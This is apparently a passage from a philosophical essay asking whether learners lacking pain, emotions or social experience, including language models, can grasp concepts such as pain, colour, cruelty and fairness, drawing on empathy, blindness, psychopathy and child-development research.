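Tully and Petrinovic (2016), in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, discuss an experiment in which Mischkowski, Crocker and Way gave college students either 1,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or a placebo, then played them blasts of loud white noise. The students who took paracetamol found the blasts less unpleasant. They also thought the noise would be less unpleasant for another student, and felt less distress and concern about it. Tully and Petrinovic note that the drug had a moderately strong effect on distress and concern but only a rather small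 effect on judgments of what the other person felt.

The same thing happened with pleasure. In *A social analgesic?*, people read about uplifting events in other people's lives. Paracetamol reduced the pleasure they took in these stories but had no significant effect on how much pleasure they thought the characters felt.

Rütgen and colleagues gave participants a pill with no active ingredient and led them to believe it was a painkiller. These participants rated their own pain, another person's pain and the unpleasantness of seeing it lower than people who took no pill did. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, removed these effects. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) told participants under hypnosis that their right hand was numb. Seventeen people provided usable scans, which showed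 weaker responses in the insula and amygdala to photographs of hands in pain. The researchers couldn't collect pain ratings in the scanner, so nobody knows whether the participants also thought the hands hurt less.

Attempts to confirm and extend these findings have had mixed results:

- Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, rubbed a fake anaesthetic gel on the right hands of 45 people. On a scale from 0 to 8, electric shocks then hurt them 3.64 on that hand and 5.26 on the other. If people judged others' pain by consulting the matching part of their own body, injuries to right hands should have looked less painful to them. They rated injuries to right and left hands almost the same. They did find the pictures less unpleasant than a separate group had found them without any gel, but that group had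 done its ratings online, so the comparison is a loose one.
- Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave naltrexone to 35 people and expected it to increase both their own pain from electric shocks and their empathy. Their own pain went down instead, and so did their discomfort at another person's pain. Their ratings of how much the other person was hurting didn't change significantly.
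- Garrison, McDonald and colleagues, in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing, Cognitive Control*, found that a standard dose of paracetamol did not reliably change the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures.

Hartmann and colleagues call the paracetamol experiment an independent replication of the earlier placebo results. Braunstein and colleagues, who work in the same Vienna department, call it only a similar finding and write that their laboratory's placebo studies have not yet been replicated elsewhere. Braunstein and colleagues' description seems fairer, since a drug that acts on the brain is a different treatment from an inert pill.

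Studies most consistently find that reducing people's own pain makes other people's pain bother them less. It has a smaller effect on how much pain they think others are in, and several studies found no such effect. The effect on feelings may have little to do with pain in particular, because paracetamol seems to weaken reactions to pleasant things too. The finding fits the part of Véliz's account in which feeling motivates people to help. It is much less relevant to whether pain is necessary for the concept, because people still know what pain is after taking a painkiller.

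### Giraffes, parrots and the colour of a stop sign

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. A blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact correctly but think that "yellow" describes how their petals feel.

Real blind people don't make this mistake. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, cite earlier research on Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that only physical things have colours and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults know much more. According to *Consensus Paper*, many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and they know that people arrange colours in a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who have been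 blind since early life even think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

Kim and her colleagues studied how blind people learn what animals look like. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs identically. The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them.

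| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worse on colour than on any other feature tested. Sighted people very consistently made piles of white animals, pink animals and so on, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, because it is the easiest feature to describe.

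Kim and colleagues think blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who learns that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. The blind participants' disagreements with the sighted support this explanation. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich differs most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the others have long necks and legs. Most blind people (63%) chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning sometimes made them more accurate than sighted people. More than half said correctly that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted people said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

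Locke's writings suggest another explanation, which Kim and colleagues can't fully rule out. Blind people know shapes and textures by touch, so when they hear that something is round, they can connect the word to balls and cups they have held. They have no such experience to connect with "grey". On this explanation, people learn best from words that relate to something they have experienced.

Researchers also dispute whether the blind participants had to infer anything. In a published reply, Molly Lewis and colleagues argued that the statistics of text explain part of the result. "Crow" and "pigeon" occur in similar sentences, so a learner who only tracked which words appear in similar contexts would tend to group them together. This is hard to distinguish from inference, because people write about animals of the same kind in similar ways. If the reply is right, it supports the case for learning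 from text, since language models are very good at tracking such patterns. But blind participants who attributed fur to hippos seem to be applying a general rule about mammals, and a learner that relied on sentences about hippos should have been less likely to make that mistake.

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and other colleagues asked blind and sighted adults what colour particular things usually are, and tested whether they understood why things have the colours they do. According to Kim's summary, reposted in New Savanna's *theories of color among blind people* (2021), the blind participants often disagreed about the colours of objects such as strawberries and stop signs. But when the researchers described an object that nobody had come across before, blind and sighted people made the same predictions about its colour. Both groups considered whether the object was natural or made by people, and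 whether its colour mattered to its function. The National Eye Institute (2021) reports that both groups understood, for example, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

Kim argues that blind people develop an "intuitive theory" of colour, and that they are more likely to learn this theory than arbitrary facts about which thing has which colour. The theory is useful whenever people talk about ripe fruit, uniforms or paint, whereas there are thousands of separate colour facts, and forgetting one makes no difference to the rest. This is still surprising, because a single sentence can tell you that strawberries are red, while hardly anyone explains why all stop signs have to match. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, thinks blind people almost certainly get this knowledge from language. Kim says more cautiously that language is part of the answer, but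 that exactly how people acquire the information is an open question.

### Which parts of a concept words can carry

Knowledge of pain divides in a similar way. Some of it forms a theory: injuries usually hurt, anaesthetics stop the hurting, fear makes pain worse, and people will give up a lot to avoid it. These facts explain one another and come up constantly in conversation, so a learner who cannot feel pain should acquire them well. Other facts have to be told to the learner, as a blind person has to be told the colour of a flamingo. For example, nobody could work out from anatomy that a small paper cut stings as much as it does. Danziger's patients had evidently been told about the drilled tooth, and they had more trouble with cases nobody had described to them.

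This suggests that learners without the experience are most likely to go wrong with moral words when they have to notice for themselves that something hurts. They should do well on questions such as whether it is worse to hurt someone for fun or by accident, because the answer follows from things people often say. For example, a warehouse manager with congenital insensitivity to pain would readily agree that it is cruel to make an injured man lift boxes, but he might not notice that a worker who has gone quiet since a fall is injured. His mistake would be about whether the worker is hurt, and he would apply "cruel" correctly once someone told him. A chatbot that reads the worker's description of the fall has more to go on than the manager, provided that the worker mentions the pain.

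None of these tests measures the phenomenal concept that Mary gains when she burns her hand. A blind person can place red next to orange and explain why stop signs are red without knowing how red looks, and a patient who cannot feel pain can rate a toothache at eight without knowing how it feels. Matching answers are good evidence that people can learn the relations within a concept, its causes and many of its applications from words, but no evidence that they can learn the feeling that way. If Kahane is right that we learn why pain is bad by feeling it, the patients might still lack that knowledge, though they may have learned something close to it from their own grief.

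### Lacking one experience and lacking all of them

Even if people can understand pain without feeling it, and colour without seeing it, it doesn't follow that a language model can understand both without feeling or seeing anything. People who lack one kind of experience may be able to understand it by drawing on the other experiences they have, which doesn't show that a model with no experience at all could do the same.

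Danziger's patients cannot feel pain, but they have most of the other experiences that help people understand harm. They get frightened and tired, they can be humiliated, and they lose people they love. When a patient hears that a burn is unbearable, he already knows what it is to be unable to bear something. He can also see his sister wince, ask her what is wrong and find out that he has misjudged her. Blind people likewise have their other senses, which is why Harnad does not compare them with a language model. They also learned to speak as children, with adults who noticed what they were attending to and corrected their mistakes. A model trained only on text has been given descriptions of all this, but has no such experience to use in interpreting them.

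Defenders of learning from text can reply that the jigsaw comparison is unfair because the model does have pieces, in the form of billions of descriptions by people who had the experiences. They may be right, but studies of blind people and pain-free patients can't establish this, since everyone studied had experiences as well as descriptions. Their successes show that none of the particular experiences tested is necessary for a good working grasp of the matching concept. They don't show whether a learner needs at least some experience of things going well or badly for itself, and this can't be tested on human beings because every volunteer has felt something.

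We can't assume that language models share these failures either. Blind adults may disagree about animals' colours partly because each of them has heard a limited number of remarks on the subject, whereas a language model has read far more sentences than anyone hears in a lifetime. It could therefore know many facts that the blind participants missed while lacking experiences that they all had. To find out what a model has learned about pain, researchers have to test the model itself.

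## Cruelty and wrongness: whether moral emotions are needed

Knowing how much something hurts doesn't tell you whether it was cruel. A nurse who changes the dressing on a burn may cause far more pain than a boy who keeps flicking a smaller boy's ear, but only the boy is being cruel. Many philosophers think moral emotions, such as indignation and guilt, help people tell the difference. If they are right, a learner could have a good third-person concept of pain and still not grasp "cruel" or "wrong".

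### What thick concepts combine

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he held that such concepts are "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". For example, if a joke is cruel, that is normally a reason not to tell it. But whether it is cruel depends on what the joke is like, and a joke that is bad only because it goes on too long isn't cruel.

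On the simplest account, the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick word can be separated. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives a formula in the spirit of the philosophers Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare. "This is X" means that this has the descriptive qualities A, B, C and so on, and that the speaker approves or disapproves of it because of them. A learner without emotions could then find out which acts have A, B and C without disapproving of them.

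It is surprisingly hard to state the conditions that make an act cruel. Schein (2023), in *Cruelty*, reviews dictionary and legal definitions and finds them all inadequate. One sample of American legal wording, for instance, requires someone to inflict pain deliberately and with malice. Schein remembers a boy called Eli who pulled the wings off living fireflies and threaded them into a necklace for her while they were still flashing. He meant it as a present, and perhaps the fireflies felt nothing, but she tells it as a story about cruelty. She defines cruelty, roughly, as a human being harming a creature by turning against it what should make it flourish. This definition covers the fireflies, but it relies on words like "should" and "flourish", which are hardly neutral descriptions.

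### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that such failures may be unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly as follows when one applies it to "cruel":

1. Suppose that "cruel" consists of a neutral description plus disapproval, and that the description alone settles which acts are cruel.
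2. An outsider could then learn to apply "cruel" correctly to new cases without understanding what the people who use it are concerned about.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "cruel" does not consist of such a description plus disapproval.

To do what step 2 describes, an outsider who has memorised a thousand cruel acts must also judge acts unlike any of them and notice when he has used the word "cruel" wrongly. Someone can be cruel by drowning kittens, by reading a shy girl's diary aloud, or by saying nothing when a dying father asks whether he was a good parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

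McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but he denies that this guarantees a pattern. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes him as writing that however long a list of examples we make, there may be no way to group just those examples together in neutral terms. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. If "cruel" is shapeless, then only someone who understands why people condemn cruel acts can see what those acts share.

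### Imagining a concern without sharing it

Williams, who endorsed the argument, held that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a word such as "chaste" to anticipate how people will use it, but need not come to share the concern behind it. For example, a grandson may be able to predict exactly which films his grandmother will call lewd, although he sees nothing wrong with any of them. Because he knows what bothers her, he can predict her reaction even to films they have never discussed.

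So even if McDowell's argument is correct, it shows at most that people need to understand someone's moral concern to have a thick concept, not that they need moral emotions. Someone could argue that the grandson can imagine his grandmother's disapproval only because he disapproves of other things, but that is a further claim about imagination, which McDowell's argument doesn't establish.

Hare thought that the outsider needs even less and can work out whether the word applies by observing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers answer that the resemblances that matter are themselves evaluative, so the two sides disagree about whether shapelessness is true. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and adds that it would not follow even if the neutral pattern were too complicated to put into words. He also doubts that shapelessness has much to do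 with values. The word "pain" may be shapeless too, since the states it covers might have nothing in common that can be described without psychological terms, but nobody would conclude from this that people need indignation to use the word.

Philosophers who split thick concepts into two parts can still accept step 3. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that to call a distribution "just" is to say that it has some properties that make it good, without saying which. An outsider can't identify those properties unless he can judge what makes distributions good. For the question of what a learner needs, step 3 therefore matters more than the dispute over how thick concepts are built.

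### A learner with a very large sample

A language model has a far larger sample of uses of "cruel" than any anthropologist collects. To see whether this helps, let d(x) be a complete neutral description of an act x. McDowell agrees that two acts with the same description are either both cruel or both not, so there is some function f for which

cruel(x) = f(d(x)).

A learner has to approximate f from examples. If "cruel" is shapeless, f has no pattern visible in the neutral descriptions. A learner given only those descriptions, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", would have to judge new acts by their neutral resemblance to old ones, and would often be wrong. For example, Finn's false report of a ship's light, described neutrally, looks much more like bringing a friend good news than like holding his head under water.

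A language model gets a different sample. People who write about cruelty also write "How could you, when he trusted you?" and "She'd been looking forward to it for weeks." They argue about whether a prank went too far, make excuses and reject other people's excuses. A model can therefore group acts by what people resent and what they accept as a justification, which are the kind of resemblances McDowell thinks an outsider misses. The model is closer to Williams's anthropologist, who has spent years listening to people explain themselves, than to McDowell's outsider.

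If such a model applies "cruel" correctly to new kinds of act, its success won't refute step 3, since it may have succeeded by learning what people are concerned about. But the argument gives no reason to expect the model to fail. The model needs some internal state that tracks the concern well enough to predict how it applies to new acts. The argument works equally well whether or not we call this imagination.

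A large sample may help less when the usual verdict is mistaken, as with the trimming of puppies' claws. Hardly anyone once thought it cruel to boil a lobster alive, and somebody had to be troubled by it before that view could change. A person who minds cruelty has a reason to look for it where nobody has reported it, unlike a system that only predicts how words are used. However, the argument for sparing the lobster is that it seems to respond to injury much as other animals do. Following this argument requires only the ability to follow an analogy, and old arguments about slaves, children and horses contain many similar analogies to learn from.

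### Rodogno and the blind user of colour words

Raffaele Rodogno makes a more direct case for emotions, in a 2016 chapter on robots. He concentrates on "morally wrong", which is a thin concept. On the kind of view he adopts, neo-sentimentalism, to judge an act wrong is roughly to judge that certain emotions towards it would be warranted, such as guilt in the person who did it and anger in everyone else. As Semler presents it, his argument goes roughly like this:

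1. To have a concept is to be able to use it correctly.
2. To use "morally wrong" correctly, one must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", in other words know when they are warranted.
3. Nobody who is unable to feel these emotions can fully master this.
4. So a robot that feels nothing does not have the concept.

Rodogno supports step 3 with an analogy. A blind woman has an instrument that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can call tomatoes red and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people do. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with happiness, tiredness or calm, because "these connections work precisely through the specific phenomenology of different colors". On his view, blue calms people because of how it looks. Similarly, he thinks there are aspects of morality that only someone with moral emotions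 can grasp.

One of Semler's three replies is that Rodogno requires too much for someone to have a concept. The blind woman may miss some inferences about red, but it is implausible that she therefore has no concept of red, just as it is implausible that Mary lacked one in her black-and-white room.

Semler also doubts that the woman has to miss these inferences. She can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even what happens in their brains when it does. She might work out that red suggests anger, since blood and fire are red. Blind adults learn a great deal about colour. This reply is convincing for connections that somebody has already noticed. But if a paint company invents a new shade, the blind woman has to ask someone how it affects mood, while a sighted woman can look at it and feel her mood change. Finding out more slowly is a real disadvantage, but the blind woman can still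 understand the answer.

Her remaining reply is that we can't assume a system without feelings would misuse "morally wrong". She thinks we may find out only by building such systems. She also points out that a zombie, which acts just as we do but feels nothing, would use the term as we do. This example alone wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that having a concept involves more than using a term. But Semler cites Rodogno himself for the definition of concepts in step 1, and by that definition the zombie has the concept.

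There is also a gap between steps 2 and 3, because knowing when an emotion is warranted is different from feeling it. A woman who has never been jealous can tell that her brother's jealousy is unreasonable if she knows that his wife was at choir practice, as she had told him. Conversely, a train driver may feel terrible guilt after a man jumps in front of his train, although the driver did nothing wrong. To use "wrong" correctly, he has to recognise that his guilt is out of place, and feeling guilty doesn't teach him that.

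Emotions may still matter for understanding *why* something is wrong. Alison Hills lists abilities that such understanding requires, including following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler argues that none of them requires feeling. Paulina Sliwa objects that people sometimes know that something is wrong but can't explain it, and that feelings give them a fuller picture of what makes it wrong. A man might leave a party uneasy about how his friends talked to the waiter, and only realise the next day that they were mocking the waiter's accent. But Sliwa allows that there are other routes to the same knowledge, so feelings are one good way to understand a wrong rather than a requirement for every learner.

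### The amoralist

An older debate about motivation includes a case similar to Rodogno's blind woman, a person philosophers call an amoralist. An example is a landlord who agrees that it is wrong to evict a sick tenant in January. He can explain why, and he judges other cases as everyone else does. But he is not at all reluctant to evict the tenant, and he isn't depressed, tired or tempted by the money.

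David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), defends the natural description of this man as someone who knows what is wrong and doesn't care. On this view, called externalism, the landlord has the concept but lacks a desire, such as concern for the tenant or a wish to do what is right. Internalists think moral judgment and motivation are more closely connected. They say the landlord hasn't fully mastered the word "wrong", and so doesn't really judge the eviction to be wrong. Hare suggested in 1952 that such people use moral words as if in inverted commas, to mean what *other* people call wrong.

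Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that always applying "wrong" correctly can't settle whether an amoralist has mastered the word, though an externalist will say that he obviously has. Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth whose machine lets him feel the colours of surfaces through his skin, so that he uses colour words as reliably as anyone else. Some philosophers would say that this person has mastered colour words, while others would say that mastery requires the ability to have the right visual experiences. Both sides agree about how reliably he uses the words, so his reliability can't settle their dispute.

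This is a fair point, but it favors neither side, so Smith needs another argument to show that motivation is part of mastery. He points out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. A woman whose sister persuades her that it is wrong to eat veal will order something else next time. If judgment and motivation are separate, she must already have wanted to do whatever turns out to be right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care about the calf and not about rightness as such. Externalists can answer that a decent person may care about both, particularly when she isn't sure what she ought to do.

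Even if Smith is right, it doesn't follow that people need moral emotions. He requires only that someone who judges an act wrong be motivated to avoid it, unless she is being irrational. Semler argues that a desire need not involve any feeling. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard will cross the room to get one, but her desire may not feel like anything. A being without feelings could want others to be well off in the same way. Smith's view is therefore a problem for a learner that has no desires, but not for one that has desires without feelings.

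The internalist's case is also weaker for "cruel" than for "wrong", since a bully may choose a remark *because* it is cruel.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are the closest thing to real amoralists. Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Moral appearances*, calls robots that follow moral rules without emotions "psychopathic". Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy in prisoners with a twenty-item checklist, scored from 0 to 40, that includes lack of remorse, shallow emotions and a varied criminal record. Semler reports a common view that psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but share very little of the feeling.

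Psychologists have mostly tested whether people grasp moral wrongness by asking whether they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people think it would be wrong to hit a classmate even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the teacher didn't mind. They also consider hitting more serious, and explain that it hurts someone. Young children already draw this distinction.

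In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), James Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. He compared ten psychopaths with ten other men, all from British secure hospitals. Each man heard short stories in which children broke moral or conventional rules, and said whether the act was permissible, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. The other men distinguished the two kinds of rule, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

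The psychopaths in Blair's study treated conventions as moral rules, saying that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. He suggested that they wanted to show the staff how much they had reformed, and overdid it because they couldn't tell which rules mattered more. But a man who can tell the difference might also condemn everything if he thinks it will help him get released.

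In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test to remove this incentive. They told 109 prisoners with varying psychopathy scores that half the acts on a list were ones that people consider wrong even where no rule forbids them, and asked them to pick out those acts. Because the number was fixed, prisoners couldn't impress the researchers by calling every act wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

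This study is much larger than Blair's and addresses his most serious problem. But the prisoners could succeed by knowing what *other people* consider wrong. Hare's man who uses moral words in inverted commas would get a perfect score, so the result can't persuade an internalist that psychopaths make genuine moral judgments. It does show that people with high psychopathy scores can sort acts correctly, which is what Rodogno's first step requires.

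A later review, *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018), combined the results of earlier studies and found only small differences. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was about 0.16 for decisions about moral dilemmas and about 0.10 for moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

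One of the clearer differences concerns accidents. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose a model of how people judge simple harmful acts. In one of their examples, a man on a swing knocks into someone he hasn't seen behind him. The victim's distress upsets an onlooker, who at once thinks badly of the man. She then realises it was an accident and has to suppress her first reaction. If the model is right, someone who is barely affected by others' distress should have less to suppress, and should forgive accidents more easily.

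In *Psychopathy increases perceived moral permissibility of accidents* (2012), Liane Young and her colleagues asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to judge intentional harms, failed attempts to harm, accidents and harmless acts. The psychopaths differed from the others only on accidents, which they considered more permissible. This looks more like a weaker reaction to the victim than a mistake about wrongness, because many philosophers would say that a blameless accident isn't wrong.

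These studies are much better evidence that psychopaths lack moral motivation than that they lack moral concepts. Psychopaths can generally say which acts are wrong, and they differ from other people far more in behaviour than in judgment. Blair's finding about victims' welfare is the best evidence that some of them have a poorer grasp of *why* acts are wrong, but it comes from ten men. Paul Litton suggests that psychopaths also behave as they do because they are bad at governing themselves in general, and neglect their own long-term interests as well as other people's. A psychopath may commit a fraud even though he knows that it is wrong and that he will probably go back to prison for it.

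## Fairness: whether taking part in social life is needed

Pain and indignation are feelings, so we can reasonably ask whether someone who has never felt them could understand "suffering" or "wrong". It is harder to say which feeling someone must have had to understand "unfair".

Suppose two sisters inherit their mother's house in equal halves. Nora gave up her job to nurse their mother for six years, while Ruth lived abroad and phoned on Sundays. Whether the split is fair depends on the shares, on whether the nursing gives Nora a claim to more, and on procedure, since Ruth may have talked their mother into changing her will. Nora may feel bitter, Ruth may feel relieved, and their solicitor may feel nothing, yet all three could agree that the split is unfair.

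*The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* connects fairness with several emotions, including shame, guilt and pride. It adds that people also turn down a small share when refusing doesn't change what anyone else gets. In that case they may just be frustrated at getting less than they could have had.

No single feeling stands out, so the question is whether people have to take part in social life to know what fairness is. "Knowing what fairness is" could mean three things:

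- **Knowing the rules.** A boy can say that you take turns on the slide and don't push in.
- **Recognising an unfair act under a new description.** A manager moves the weekly meeting to half past five, when one member of her team has to collect his son from nursery. No rule about turns or queues covers this, but his colleagues can see that it is unfair to him.
- **Having been treated unfairly.** This is a fact about someone's past and not a skill, but it may teach her what it is like to be passed over, or to complain and not be believed.

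A toddler whose brother always grabs the bigger half of the biscuit has been treated unfairly before she knows any rules.

### Learning from other children's reactions

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his successors, known as social domain theorists, hold that children work out moral concepts from what they see people do to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* quotes his example of a nursery school child who wants a swing, pushes another child off it and hits him. Turiel thinks a girl who sees this doesn't need to be told it is wrong. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, considers the pusher's reason, compares what happened with what would have happened if he had left the other child alone, and concludes that people shouldn't act like that. She can't learn conventions this way, because nothing that happens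 when a boy wears pyjamas to school shows her that he shouldn't.

If Turiel is right, the two kinds of wrongdoing should provoke different reactions. Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, looked for this difference among children aged three to five at ten Californian preschools. Their first results, from four of the schools, cover 98 incidents. A judge who didn't know the hypothesis classified 48 as moral because somebody suffered an injury, a loss or some other injustice. The judge classified the other 50 as conventional because a child had only disrupted the school's order, for example by skipping indoors.

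In 46 of the 50 conventional incidents, only an adult responded, usually with an order or a request. In three of the other four, a child copied what an adult had said. At the three schools where teachers reacted to moral incidents at all, a child responded in 82.5% of these incidents and an adult in 37.5%. The child was almost always the victim, who often cried or shouted, and hit back about a third of the time. Teachers were equally vehement about both kinds of incident, so children couldn't have told the incidents apart by how cross the adults were.

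The researchers also asked children who had seen an incident whether it would have been wrong without a rule against it. Their answers matched the judge's classification in 43 of 46 cases. In the later journal version, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), they matched in 83% of cases. That version also found that children and adults responded to moral incidents equally often, so the early figures probably overstate how much of the reaction comes from other children.

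Part of the result follows from the definitions, because an incident counted as moral only if someone lost out, and people who lose out tend to complain. The study does show that a four-year-old who snatches a toy usually gets immediate information about what is wrong with snatching. It did not test whether children learn from this information, or whether they could learn the same thing in another way.

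The information children received also included a lot of talk. When teachers did step in over a moral incident, they often explained the victim's loss or encouraged the victim to say how he felt. Essler and Paulus, in *Caregivers’ Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children’s Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, found that caregivers' explanations supported young children's disapproval of their own misdeeds, whereas reprimands and physical intervention predicted distress and anger. If much of what children learn about morality comes from explanations, a learner that only reads has access to a good part of the same information.

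As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turiel also doesn't explain how the girl by the swing knows which motives are valid. This gap matters particularly for fairness. The girl needs to know that wanting a swing is a poor reason to take it, while having waited ten minutes for a turn is a good reason to be given it. This is knowledge of who has a claim to the swing, so she seems to need some idea of fairness before she can learn from the scene.

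*The normative turn in early moral development* defends a theory of where this idea might come from. On this theory, children under three who do things together come to see one another as equally deserving partners. At around three, they start to treat their partners fairly and to object when other people break norms. Two girls who hauled a heavy box across a room together would then expect to share what is in it. If the theory is right, children learn more about fairness from taking part in shared activities than from watching a fight.

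### Turning down an unequal share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of similar age sat facing each other across a device with two trays, on which an experimenter put treats. One child, the actor, could pull a green handle, which tipped the trays outwards and gave both children their treats, or a red handle, which dropped all the treats into a bowl in the middle so that neither child got any.

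Each actor made sixteen decisions. In half of them, each child was offered one treat. In the other half, 429 of the actors were offered one treat for themselves and four for the other child, and the remaining 437 were offered the reverse. The researchers counted children as averse to inequality if they rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones. Rejecting an offer always left the actor with fewer treats and never helped the other child.

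In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less, by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada but only by ten in the Mexican community, a Maya village of about 500 people. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to reject offers that gave them *more*, several years later. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, found that children rejected the smaller share from about four and the larger share from about eight. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found that Finnish children as young as five rejected the larger share, preferring to throw an extra item away rather than keep it.

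Blake and colleagues suggest that a four-year-old who discards five treats so that another boy can't have four of them may be protecting his status against a rival rather than thinking about fairness. They also suggest that Maya children in a close-knit village may compete less. Giving up an advantage is better evidence of a concern with fairness, though a child who does so may only want to look fair.

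The game measures what children will give up for equality, not whether they understand it, so children in Peru or India may still have the concept of fairness. Few people anywhere would throw away four sweets because a neighbour got one, but those who keep the sweets can still call the division unfair. Preschoolers in the United States already know that people are supposed to share equally, but are reluctant to do it when they would end up with less.

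Children in all seven societies presumably play, share and quarrel, yet in four of those societies they did not come to reject an advantage at the ages tested. Taking part in social life is therefore not enough to produce this reaction, and what the adults around children expect probably matters too. Blake and colleagues note that Western societies emphasise norms of equality and that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, though they can't confirm that this explains the Ugandan result.

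*Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes experiments in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet got both of two items than when each puppet got one, which suggests that they expected an equal division. Similar experiments found such expectations at 15 months, and *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* cites evidence from four-month-olds. Infants that young have never negotiated or understood an explanation. If these experiments measure an expectation about shares, and not just surprise at a lopsided scene, then part of our idea of fairness may come from neither disputes nor instruction.

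### Learning rules from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives instruction and example a much larger role. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, he, Kumar and colleagues try to explain some subtle moral distinctions without appealing to emotion or an innate moral grammar. They think a child can infer these distinctions from the examples she comes across, using a principle that also helps explain how children learn words.

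Suppose a boy starts at a new school and sees a teacher tell off three children for pushing into the lunch queue. He considers two possible rules. The narrow one forbids pushing in. The wide one also forbids standing by while someone else pushes in. If there are N equally likely ways to break a rule, the probability of seeing any particular n of them is

P(examples | rule) = (1/N)ⁿ.

Suppose there are 10 ways to break the narrow rule and 20 ways to break the wide one. The three examples then have a probability of (1/10)³ under the narrow rule and (1/20)³ under the wide one, which is one-eighth as large. If the boy thought the two rules equally likely at first, he should now think the narrow one eight times as likely as the wide one. This is called the size principle. If the wide rule were in force, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody got into trouble for standing by.

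People seem to learn rules narrowly. A blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes experiments in which people saw examples of actions that caused a forbidden outcome. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome.

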